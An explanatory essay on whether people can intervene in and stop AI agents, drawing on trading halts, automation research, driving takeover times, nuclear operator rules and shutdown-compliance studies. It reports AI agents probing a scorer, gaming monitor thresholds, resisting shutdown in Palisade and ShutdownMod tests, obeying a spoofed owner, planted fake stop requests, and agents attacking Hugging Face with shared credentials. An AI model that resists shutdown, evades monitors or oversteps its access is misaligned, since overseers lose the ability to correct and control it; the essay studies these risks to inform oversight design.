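Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades. What happened to Knight Capital, an American trading company, on 1 August 2012 shows why they are useful. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), technicians installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an old function started running again and kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

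Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to an automatic control. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function there as well.

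Even if halting all trading by mistake had cost Knight $5 million and staff had needed only five minutes to check, stopping without asking would have been worthwhile once the chance of a real fault passed about 9%. A rule to stop trading when the account passed its limit would also have been simple to automate, because it required no judgement about why the orders were going out.

Market-wide halts are harder to assess. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pauses are meant to give investors time to think, but traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the level that triggers a halt.

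Trading halts appeared to speed up selling in China's stock market in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the second limit within a few minutes of reopening from the first halt. Regulators suspended the system after four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the currency and the economy, so the halts may have sped up a fall that would have happened anyway. But the two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

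*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that a circuit breaker narrows the range of prices over the day but makes them more volatile. It also makes a halt more likely as the price nears the trigger, which is known as the magnet effect. In the United States, trading halted four times in March 2020, but a working group of exchanges and financial firms found no significant magnet effect. This is limited evidence, because it comes from only four halts during a pandemic and the group was reviewing a system that its own members help run.

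Research on what happens after a halt is also mixed. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) found that volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full day after a halt in an individual share than after similar periods when trading continued. People at the exchange ordered those halts, often because of news, and the comparison may not have removed all the effects of the news. In a study of the Tel Aviv exchange during the 1987 crash, Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) found that halts smoothed the fall in prices without reducing its overall size.

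There is therefore a much stronger case for stopping one faulty trading program than for halting a market full of people who can anticipate the stop. Most AI agents that make mistakes resemble Knight's server, which could not change its behaviour to avoid a limit. Agents that reason about their monitors are more like traders. If such an agent expects to be stopped after a certain number of suspicious actions, it could take the most valuable ones first or stay just below that number. Nobody has measured a magnet effect in AI agents, but OpenAI's agents spent days in July trying to work out how an automated scorer would judge them. A company could make the stop harder to predict by hiding the exact trigger from the agent and varying it between runs.

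## Can a person intervene in time?

Leaving a decision to a person is useful only if the person can act before the damage is done. Supervising an AI system can mean watching for a rare fault, taking control at short notice or approving actions one at a time. These jobs are hard for different reasons, so a company that promises human oversight should specify which job the person will do.

### Watching for a rare fault

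*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers industrial plants and flight decks, describes how engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to check that the automation is working. Earlier vigilance experiments had shown that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

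Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and such failures are as rare and as easy to miss as the problems it monitors for. More than three decades later, Strauch (2017), a retired US transport safety official, found that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved.

People can also overlook a visible fault because a machine did not flag it, or follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this tendency, called automation bias, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

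*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten images to build trust, then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
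|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers and radiologists might soon learn to distrust a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

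The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found no sign of automation bias in four studies, though it found the bias in nine others. Five of those nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work that resembled their real jobs. This suggests that some of the bias seen in the laboratory comes from participants' lack of interest. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

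A coding agent's mistakes can be hard to catch because they can look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that passed the automatic checks, while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose these defects, or saw evidence of them and misread it.

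In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". People are evidently poor judges of their own attentiveness. A company would probably gain more from a monitor that makes hidden faults visible than from reminding staff to be careful.

### Taking over suddenly

The best measurements of people suddenly taking over from a machine come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest in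 an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Long time limit, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
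| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning sound, compared with a visual warning only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and warning sounds are each based on five or fewer studies. Drivers react sooner when they have less time, but a short warning can still be unsafe. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate. Both figures are well above the average takeover time.

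The gap exists because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first action, whether or not that action is a good one. A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a second analysis, which covered 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with sharper braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of those crashes, though situations that force a quick reaction are also already more dangerous. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that averages hide the slowest drivers, who matter most because collisions are outliers.

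A person needs far longer to understand a complicated system than to take over its controls. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly hasn't had this preparation and must act on very little information.

Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, timed 12 trained control-room crews as they used written procedures to diagnose simulated emergencies. The average time ranged from 320 to 625 seconds, depending on the type of emergency. In 105 runs, the crews made 11 wrong diagnoses and four that came too late. All 15 errors occurred in the types of emergency that included complex scenarios. Some of the crews might have recovered in a real emergency, since the instructors stepped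 in when time ran out.

An engineer paged at night is in a similar position. Pressing a stop button takes seconds, but choosing between pausing one agent, withdrawing its credentials and taking down a whole service requires some idea of what is happening. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and causes little loss, as with most test runs. Neither an aircraft in flight nor an AI system that hospital staff depend on meets those conditions, so the person needs time to understand the problem.

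### Approving actions one by one

Requiring approval should give a person time to intervene, because the system waits for an answer before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

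If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. To find out whether users catch the harmful commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

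Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI check) reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it let through, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop is consistent with the loss of attention Bainbridge described, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

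Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt them. Developers protecting their own work might do better. The classifier may also do worse outside the experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Anthropic's agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes. Even so, the testers caught so little that a company would need good evidence of its own before relying on routine approvals as protection.

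Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that approvals of this kind are not a meaningful safety control. That seems right for a long series of similar requests, but may not hold for every kind of approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that people read them, though many of the rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command because it explains what the agent is trying to achieve.

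### From approving to interrupting

As people get used to an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and intervene only when something looks wrong. Anthropic documented this change in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, that share is above 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, and users interrupt more often as they gain experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

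The higher interruption rate could mean that experienced users watch more closely. It could also result from the change in method, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The Decoder is more sceptical of the data, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They may also take on harder tasks, or be the users who liked the product enough to continue. Anthropic notes in the study text reprinted by The Greek Courier that approval was the default setting, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

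None of these figures shows whether experienced users stop more harmful actions. The experiment with paid testers suggests that they lose little by giving up routine approvals, but they can lose the chance to stop an action before it happens. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a database in much less time than that, before even an alert user can interrupt it.

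The change is therefore an improvement if something else holds back irreversible actions, because the person can then focus on the plan, the direction of the work and the result. Without that protection, it reduces oversight, even if the old approvals were weak. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. That is a sensible division, but each agent works unwatched most of the time, so the engineer depends on the classifier to stop anything that happens fast.

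Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Even an imperfect classifier would clearly be an improvement for those users.

### Too many alerts

Security analysts face a related problem, called alert fatigue, when most of their warnings turn out to be false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. In 2013, for example, a security tool at the American retailer Target detected the malicious software used to steal customer data, but staff did not act on its alerts. Rentier Digital's blog post *I click yes 47 times a day in Claude Code* attributes this to months of low-priority alerts. That is plausible, but a single case cannot show whether the cause was fatigue, poor procedures or an honest misjudgement.

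Suppose that 1% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of a good monitor looking for rare failures. If an analyst spends 57 seconds on each, about the pace of the unaided analysts in Bono's email trial, 100 alerts take 95 minutes. That is about three times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display. In that time, the analyst would meet one real problem on average, and would have to recognise it after dismissing dozens of false alerts. Sorting alerts is more active than watching a display, so attention may last longer, but the task does not reward the analyst for staying suspicious.

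The email trial also illustrates the risk of using a machine's verdicts to reduce analysts' workload. Analysts missed far more malicious emails when the agent had wrongly labelled them harmless. Reducing the number of false alerts is safer because it doesn't influence how analysts judge the remaining alerts.

### The nuclear operator-time rule

Nuclear engineers decide in advance which emergency actions they can leave to a person. A plant's safety analysis may "credit" an operator action, or count on it happening, only if the operator would have enough time. The 1994 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out how to determine the minimum interval to allow for an operator's response. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the criteria help engineers decide whether an operator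 may do the job or an automatic system must. If serious damage could occur before the interval is over, automatic equipment has to respond within that time. The current edition (2019) also covers how plants validate and keep track of these times.

In the 1990s, some nuclear plants tried to rely on operators to do things that equipment had done before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) criticised several of them in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The Salem plant in New Jersey had changed its emergency procedure so that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the reactor's emergency cooling to another water supply after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this in time in the hardest case, when a valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis had left out mistakes that operators might make.

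A later NRC report on fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. The available time runs from the first sign that the crew needs to act until the harm would occur. A panel of experts recommended that this time be at least twice what crews take in a realistic demonstration.

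The panel arrived at this margin by working through examples. In one, the demonstration took 24 minutes. The experts then added time for smoke, poor radio contact and other complications, and mostly arrived at totals between 1.25 and 2 times the original figure. Under their rule, a plant could rely on that crew only if the crew had at least 48 minutes. The factor of two is a small group's judgement, and a company might reasonably choose a larger one for unfamiliar systems.

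The same reasoning applies to AI. Let T be the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until the harm becomes serious. Detection takes D minutes, which leaves T − D. In that time, a person has to decide what to do (J) and the stop has to take effect (S). With the panel's margin, a company can rely on a person if

2 × (J + S) ≤ T − D

If an agent makes 100 wrong changes a minute to a customer database, and the company can repair up to 5,000 of them without much trouble, T is 50 minutes. If a monitor raises an alert after five minutes, 45 minutes remain. If staff need 20 minutes to decide and one minute to stop the agent, that takes 21 minutes, or 42 with the margin, so the company can rely on them to stop it.

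At night, the engineer on call may need another ten minutes to get to a computer. That raises the requirement to 62 minutes, so software should pause the agent instead. Alternatively, the company could limit the agent to 50 changes a minute at night. That would double T to 100 minutes and leave 95 minutes after the alert, enough for the engineer to intervene.

A person may be able to intervene in time at one stage of an incident but not at another. In the Hugging Face attack, the first credentials leaked too quickly for a person to prevent the leak, but the later spread was slow enough for a responder to stop most of it after a prompt alert.

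If a person would be too slow, the company can automate the first response, slow the system down or hold the dangerous action until somebody approves it. Whether an automatic stop is worth its mistakes depends on the stopping threshold. Bainbridge concluded that an industrial process should not be built if neither a person nor a machine could respond in time and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. This seems right for AI systems too.

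### How much better can people get?

The time a person needs depends on experience and the type of warning. In the driving studies, drivers who had been through one earlier takeover responded a second faster, and replacing a purely visual warning with a sound saved even more time. These are large improvements on an average of 2.72 seconds, though they show only that drivers acted sooner.

The nuclear industry also improved its operators' performance instead of automating everything they did. In the early 1980s, the NRC considered requiring more automatic controls. In an estimate described in *Item B-17*, it assumed that trained operators under severe stress would fail about once in 100 attempts and automatic controls about once in 10,000.

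The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements. By then plants had introduced better training, simulators matched to each plant, and procedures that start from the symptoms so that operators can act before they know the cause. The NRC judged that these changes, along with safety reviews of every plant, had dealt with the problem. It did not publish a before-and-after measurement of operators' errors with that decision, so the decision is good evidence of what an experienced regulator will accept but weaker evidence of how much training helps.

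Interface design can also reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. An incident team could have the responder record a first judgement before opening the investigating model's verdict. This adds to decision time, so it suits slow incidents better than fast ones. Explanations are less dependable, because they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone but can increase overreliance in other cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

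AI assistance may be most useful to the less experienced staff who often cover nights and weekends. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses made less experienced doctors more accurate, but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A company that gives its junior responders such a tool therefore still needs a specialist they can call, and has to include the time it takes to reach one in its response time.

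Staffing affects whether a person can intervene in time. A night shift already at its desks saves the ten minutes an engineer at home needs to get to a computer. Rotating the people who watch a quiet system would keep each of them within the half hour that Bainbridge gives as the limit of effective attention. None of the experiments here varied the number of people on duty, so the benefit is inferred from the time limits. It could disappear if a company responds to better tools by giving each person more agents to supervise.

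Training becomes more important as a system becomes more reliable, because operators who rarely have to intervene get little practice and lose their skills. A company that has to stop its agents twice a year will have to stage most of the incidents its responders learn from. Bainbridge recommended that such exercises teach general strategies and include faults the trainees do not expect, because trainers cannot simulate failures they have not foreseen.

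## How does being able to shut an AI system down differ from controlling it?

Even a person who steps in on time can use only the controls that the system offers. Shutdown capability is the technical means to make a system stop operating. Sustained operational control is the continuing ability to observe the system, understand its state, correct it by degrees and restore it safely. A company can have a working off switch and none of these abilities. Engineers faced the same problem with factory machinery long before AI agents existed.

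### Three ways to stop a machine

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, summarises the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has halted under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents further hazards.

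The choice of stop category affects how the machine moves as it stops. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, but stays on the path in a category 1 stop.

The standard covers machinery, but its categories apply fairly well to software. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original.

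| Stop category | What happens to the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff end its process and withdraw its access in the middle of a command | Some records may exist twice or only in part |
| 1 | It finishes the current record, notes where it got to and shuts down | It keeps acting for a few more seconds |
| 2 | It pauses with its memory intact, and staff can inspect or resume it | It may still hold working credentials |

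OpenAI's monitor for long tasks, which pauses a session until the user decides, resembles a category 2 stop. A category 1 stop relies on the agent to behave well in its last few seconds. That reliance is reasonable for an agent that has misread its instructions, but a category 1 stop would have been a poor choice for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires high-risk ones to have a stop function that overrides all others and stays in force until somebody explicitly resets it. It also warns that a sudden shutdown can create risks of its own.

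Some machines have no safe off state. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a two-legged robot whose emergency stop leaves the power on because the robot would fall over without it. Similarly, Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check.

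*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it. If a care robot develops a fault while lowering a patient into a wheelchair, it should immediately lose permission to start any new task, but cutting its power could make it drop the patient.

When a software agent is shut down, the systems that depend on it can fail. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants that provide most of its drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over several days, and people have no other source of water in the meantime. Whether an agent can be shut down safely therefore depends on what is ready to take over, such as a manual procedure or an older version of the software.

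People can also come to depend on an AI system without noticing. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a system whose main goal is to be switched off, so that it shuts itself down if it becomes capable enough to escape its restrictions. One of his worries is that people might rely on such a system for years, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way to shut itself down.

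### What a shutdown leaves undone

Even a clean stop leaves responders with a good deal of work:

- The agent's past actions remain in effect. Perez notes that tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent to other systems may still run.
- Leaked data stay with whoever received them.
- Passwords, digital keys and accounts keep working until they expire or somebody cancels them. OpenAI's responders had to delete accounts that agents had created.
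- Other copies of the model may still be running, like the saved version that OpenAI at first overlooked in July.
- Other agents may continue the task. The July agents shared credentials on a message board, so stopping one of them would have left hundreds able to carry on.
- The cause is still there, as it was when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July.

Conitzer points out that restarting a system right after a safety shutdown, with the safeguard loosened so that it doesn't trip again, would make the safeguard pointless. Operators are most tempted to do this when a shutdown is expensive, because every hour spent looking for the cause adds to the cost.

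The number of copies depends on how the developer distributes the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off every user. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic could shut the models down completely but lacked the finer control the order required.

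Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it, for anyone to download. A developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies that people already have, as Hetzscholdt (2026) observes in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*. Each operator can stop only its own copy, so nobody can stop them all. The developer usually can't see what the copies are doing either, so it loses the means to notice a problem as well as to end it.

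No outside company can switch off a downloaded model, which is an advantage for the people who depend on it. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when it analysed its attack logs with a model running on its own machines.

### What a person needs to be in control

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book on preventing accidents in complex systems, takes four conditions from control theory. Whoever controls a process must have a goal, be able to act on the process, have a model of how it works and be able to observe its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) use almost the same conditions for safety management, with nuclear power in mind. The Japan AI Safety Institute's criteria of observability and controllability match two of these conditions, and Leveson's list adds the need for a goal and a model.

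An off switch provides one very crude action. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists "requisite variety" among the requirements for control. This idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, is that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of problems it faces. An off switch has very little variety. The paper also treats control as relative to a particular goal. For example, the operator of a medical chatbot may control whether it is running but not whether its advice is correct. Being in control does not, however, require steering every component all the time, which would be impossible in any large system.

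People can have the right action available and still not use it well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's methods to AI, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: somebody may fail to take it, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong duration. OpenAI's response to the July incident included at least two of these errors. Nobody stopped the evaluation on 27 June, and the pause that began on 5 July ended before anyone understood the problem.

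Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They argue that someone overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only under four conditions:

- Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives its user only the appearance of a choice.
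- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. It does not require perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose mind wanders during a dull shift may lack it.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, rather than, say, to get through the queue and go home.

Causal power corresponds to Leveson's ability to act, and epistemic access covers both her model and her observations. Self-control has no obvious counterpart on her list, but two examples in Perez suggest that it should be included. In February 2026, a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use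 the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though the news coverage may have helped as much as the campaign. Training alone does not ensure that people act either. Pilots are required to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that control depends partly on how a system is designed. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. An off switch on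 its own satisfies neither condition, while a system that acts entirely by itself can meet both. Automatic emergency braking, for example, reacts to the same danger that would give a driver a reason to brake.

### Two hospitals with the same tool

Imagine two hospitals that use the same AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. Each sees 240 patients a day. When a nearby hospital closes, many of its older patients start coming to these two. The tool learned from records that included few patients over 80. Patients that old can have a serious infection without a high fever, and the tool now ranks six of them too low every day.

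| What control requires | Hospital with only an off switch | Hospital that meets every condition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and fitting intentions | Keep the queue moving | Keep the number of seriously ill patients ranked too low under a set limit |
| Ability to act | Switch the tool on or off for everyone | Correct one ranking, exclude a group of patients, or stop the tool |
| Model of the system | Staff know nothing about the training records | Staff know the records contained few patients over 80 |
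| Observation | Final rankings only | A daily comparison with nurses' rankings, by age group |
| Self-control | A manager looks in between other duties | A clinician has time set aside and authority to act |
| Tracking | The tool ranks unfamiliar patients like any others | The tool passes unfamiliar cases to a nurse |
| Tracing | Nobody can explain the tool or answer for it | The same clinician understands it and accepts responsibility |

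At the first hospital, a doctor notices after five days that several very ill patients have waited for hours. By then the tool has ranked 30 people too low. A manager switches it off, and nurses have to sort all 240 patients a day by hand, which they have not done for a year. The supplier confirms that the software has not changed, so the hospital turns the tool back on the next morning, and the errors resume.

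At the second hospital, the tool passes most of the unfamiliar cases to a nurse. On the second day, the daily comparison reveals the few it still gets wrong. The clinician stops using the tool for patients over 80, whom nurses now rank by hand, and the tool continues to rank everyone else. Staff re-examine the older patients it has already ranked. The hospital restores the tool for this group only after the supplier has retrained it and staff have tested it on recent records.

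Returning to an earlier version would not help, because the fault is that the tool is poorly matched to its patients. Eide and Holt treat such a change in surroundings as a reason to recertify the system for the new conditions, because the old certificate now provides little evidence of its safety.

Finer control also lets staff act when they are less sure that something is wrong. Suppose that waiting for a check costs $5,000 if the tool really is failing. Mistakenly shutting down the whole tool costs $20,000 in delays, and mistakenly excluding one age group costs $2,000. By the break-even rule for automatic stops, the first hospital should switch the tool off only if the chance of a real fault is above 80%. The second should exclude the age group if the chance is above 29%, provided that this prevents the same harm. An organisation that has only a drastic option will often be right to hesitate,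 but patients can be harmed during the delay.

The second hospital's arrangement takes staff time every day, including the many days when nothing is wrong. For a tool that only suggests appointment times, an off switch and a paper diary might be enough.

### Do AI models stop when told to?

Many stops are simply messages telling an agent to stop what it is doing. These work only if the model complies.

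In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

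Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance dropped to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others. According to Perez, models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's message.

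Critics argue that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The model stopped resisting once the prompt clearly stated that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models also complied when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That information would have given a model trying to survive more reason to resist.

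This is a good objection to reading the results as evidence of a survival instinct. It is less reassuring to someone who has to stop an agent, because a hurried employee may not word the request perfectly. Thorstad also notes that the results come from one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more realistic settings. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in recorded programming work and observed what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers.

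Before adding the signature check, the researchers ran the requests as plain text and also planted fake ones in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response to the fake requests was to carry on. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the highest overall rate.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
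|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a model obeys readily and has no way to check who is asking, an outsider can easily stop it too. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but obeyed only one fake request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every request. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the deployed agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights.

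The signature check removed much of this problem for most models but did not guarantee compliance. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models kept working to finish a task that was nearly done. Others responded to a budget warning by hurrying, even though the warning ended with an order to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

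Rates this low still matter when there are many agents. If a laboratory asked 1,200 agents to stop and they failed independently, about four would carry on at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate and about 140 at Qwen's. In most of the failures on the programming tasks, the agent issued its next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the July attack, though OpenAI was running it there with reduced safeguards. A model that almost always stops when asked can still do a great deal of damage before anybody knows to ask. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would give a perfect score to an agent that talked its operator out of requesting a shutdown. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Outside AI judges estimated the chance that a transcript came from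 an evaluation at about 95% or more for the programming tasks and 79% for the developer conversations.

The compliance rates matter only where the stop depends on the model, which is not the case for Control Room or withdrawn credentials.

### How many organisations can stop an agent?

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives in six countries. Of these, 26% said they could revoke a misbehaving agent's access within minutes, 55% said within hours, and 5% said they could not identify or stop such an agent at all. The share able to act within minutes was 50% among organisations that described their controls over agents as advanced, and the share unable to find or stop the agent was 18% among those just starting to discover where they used AI.

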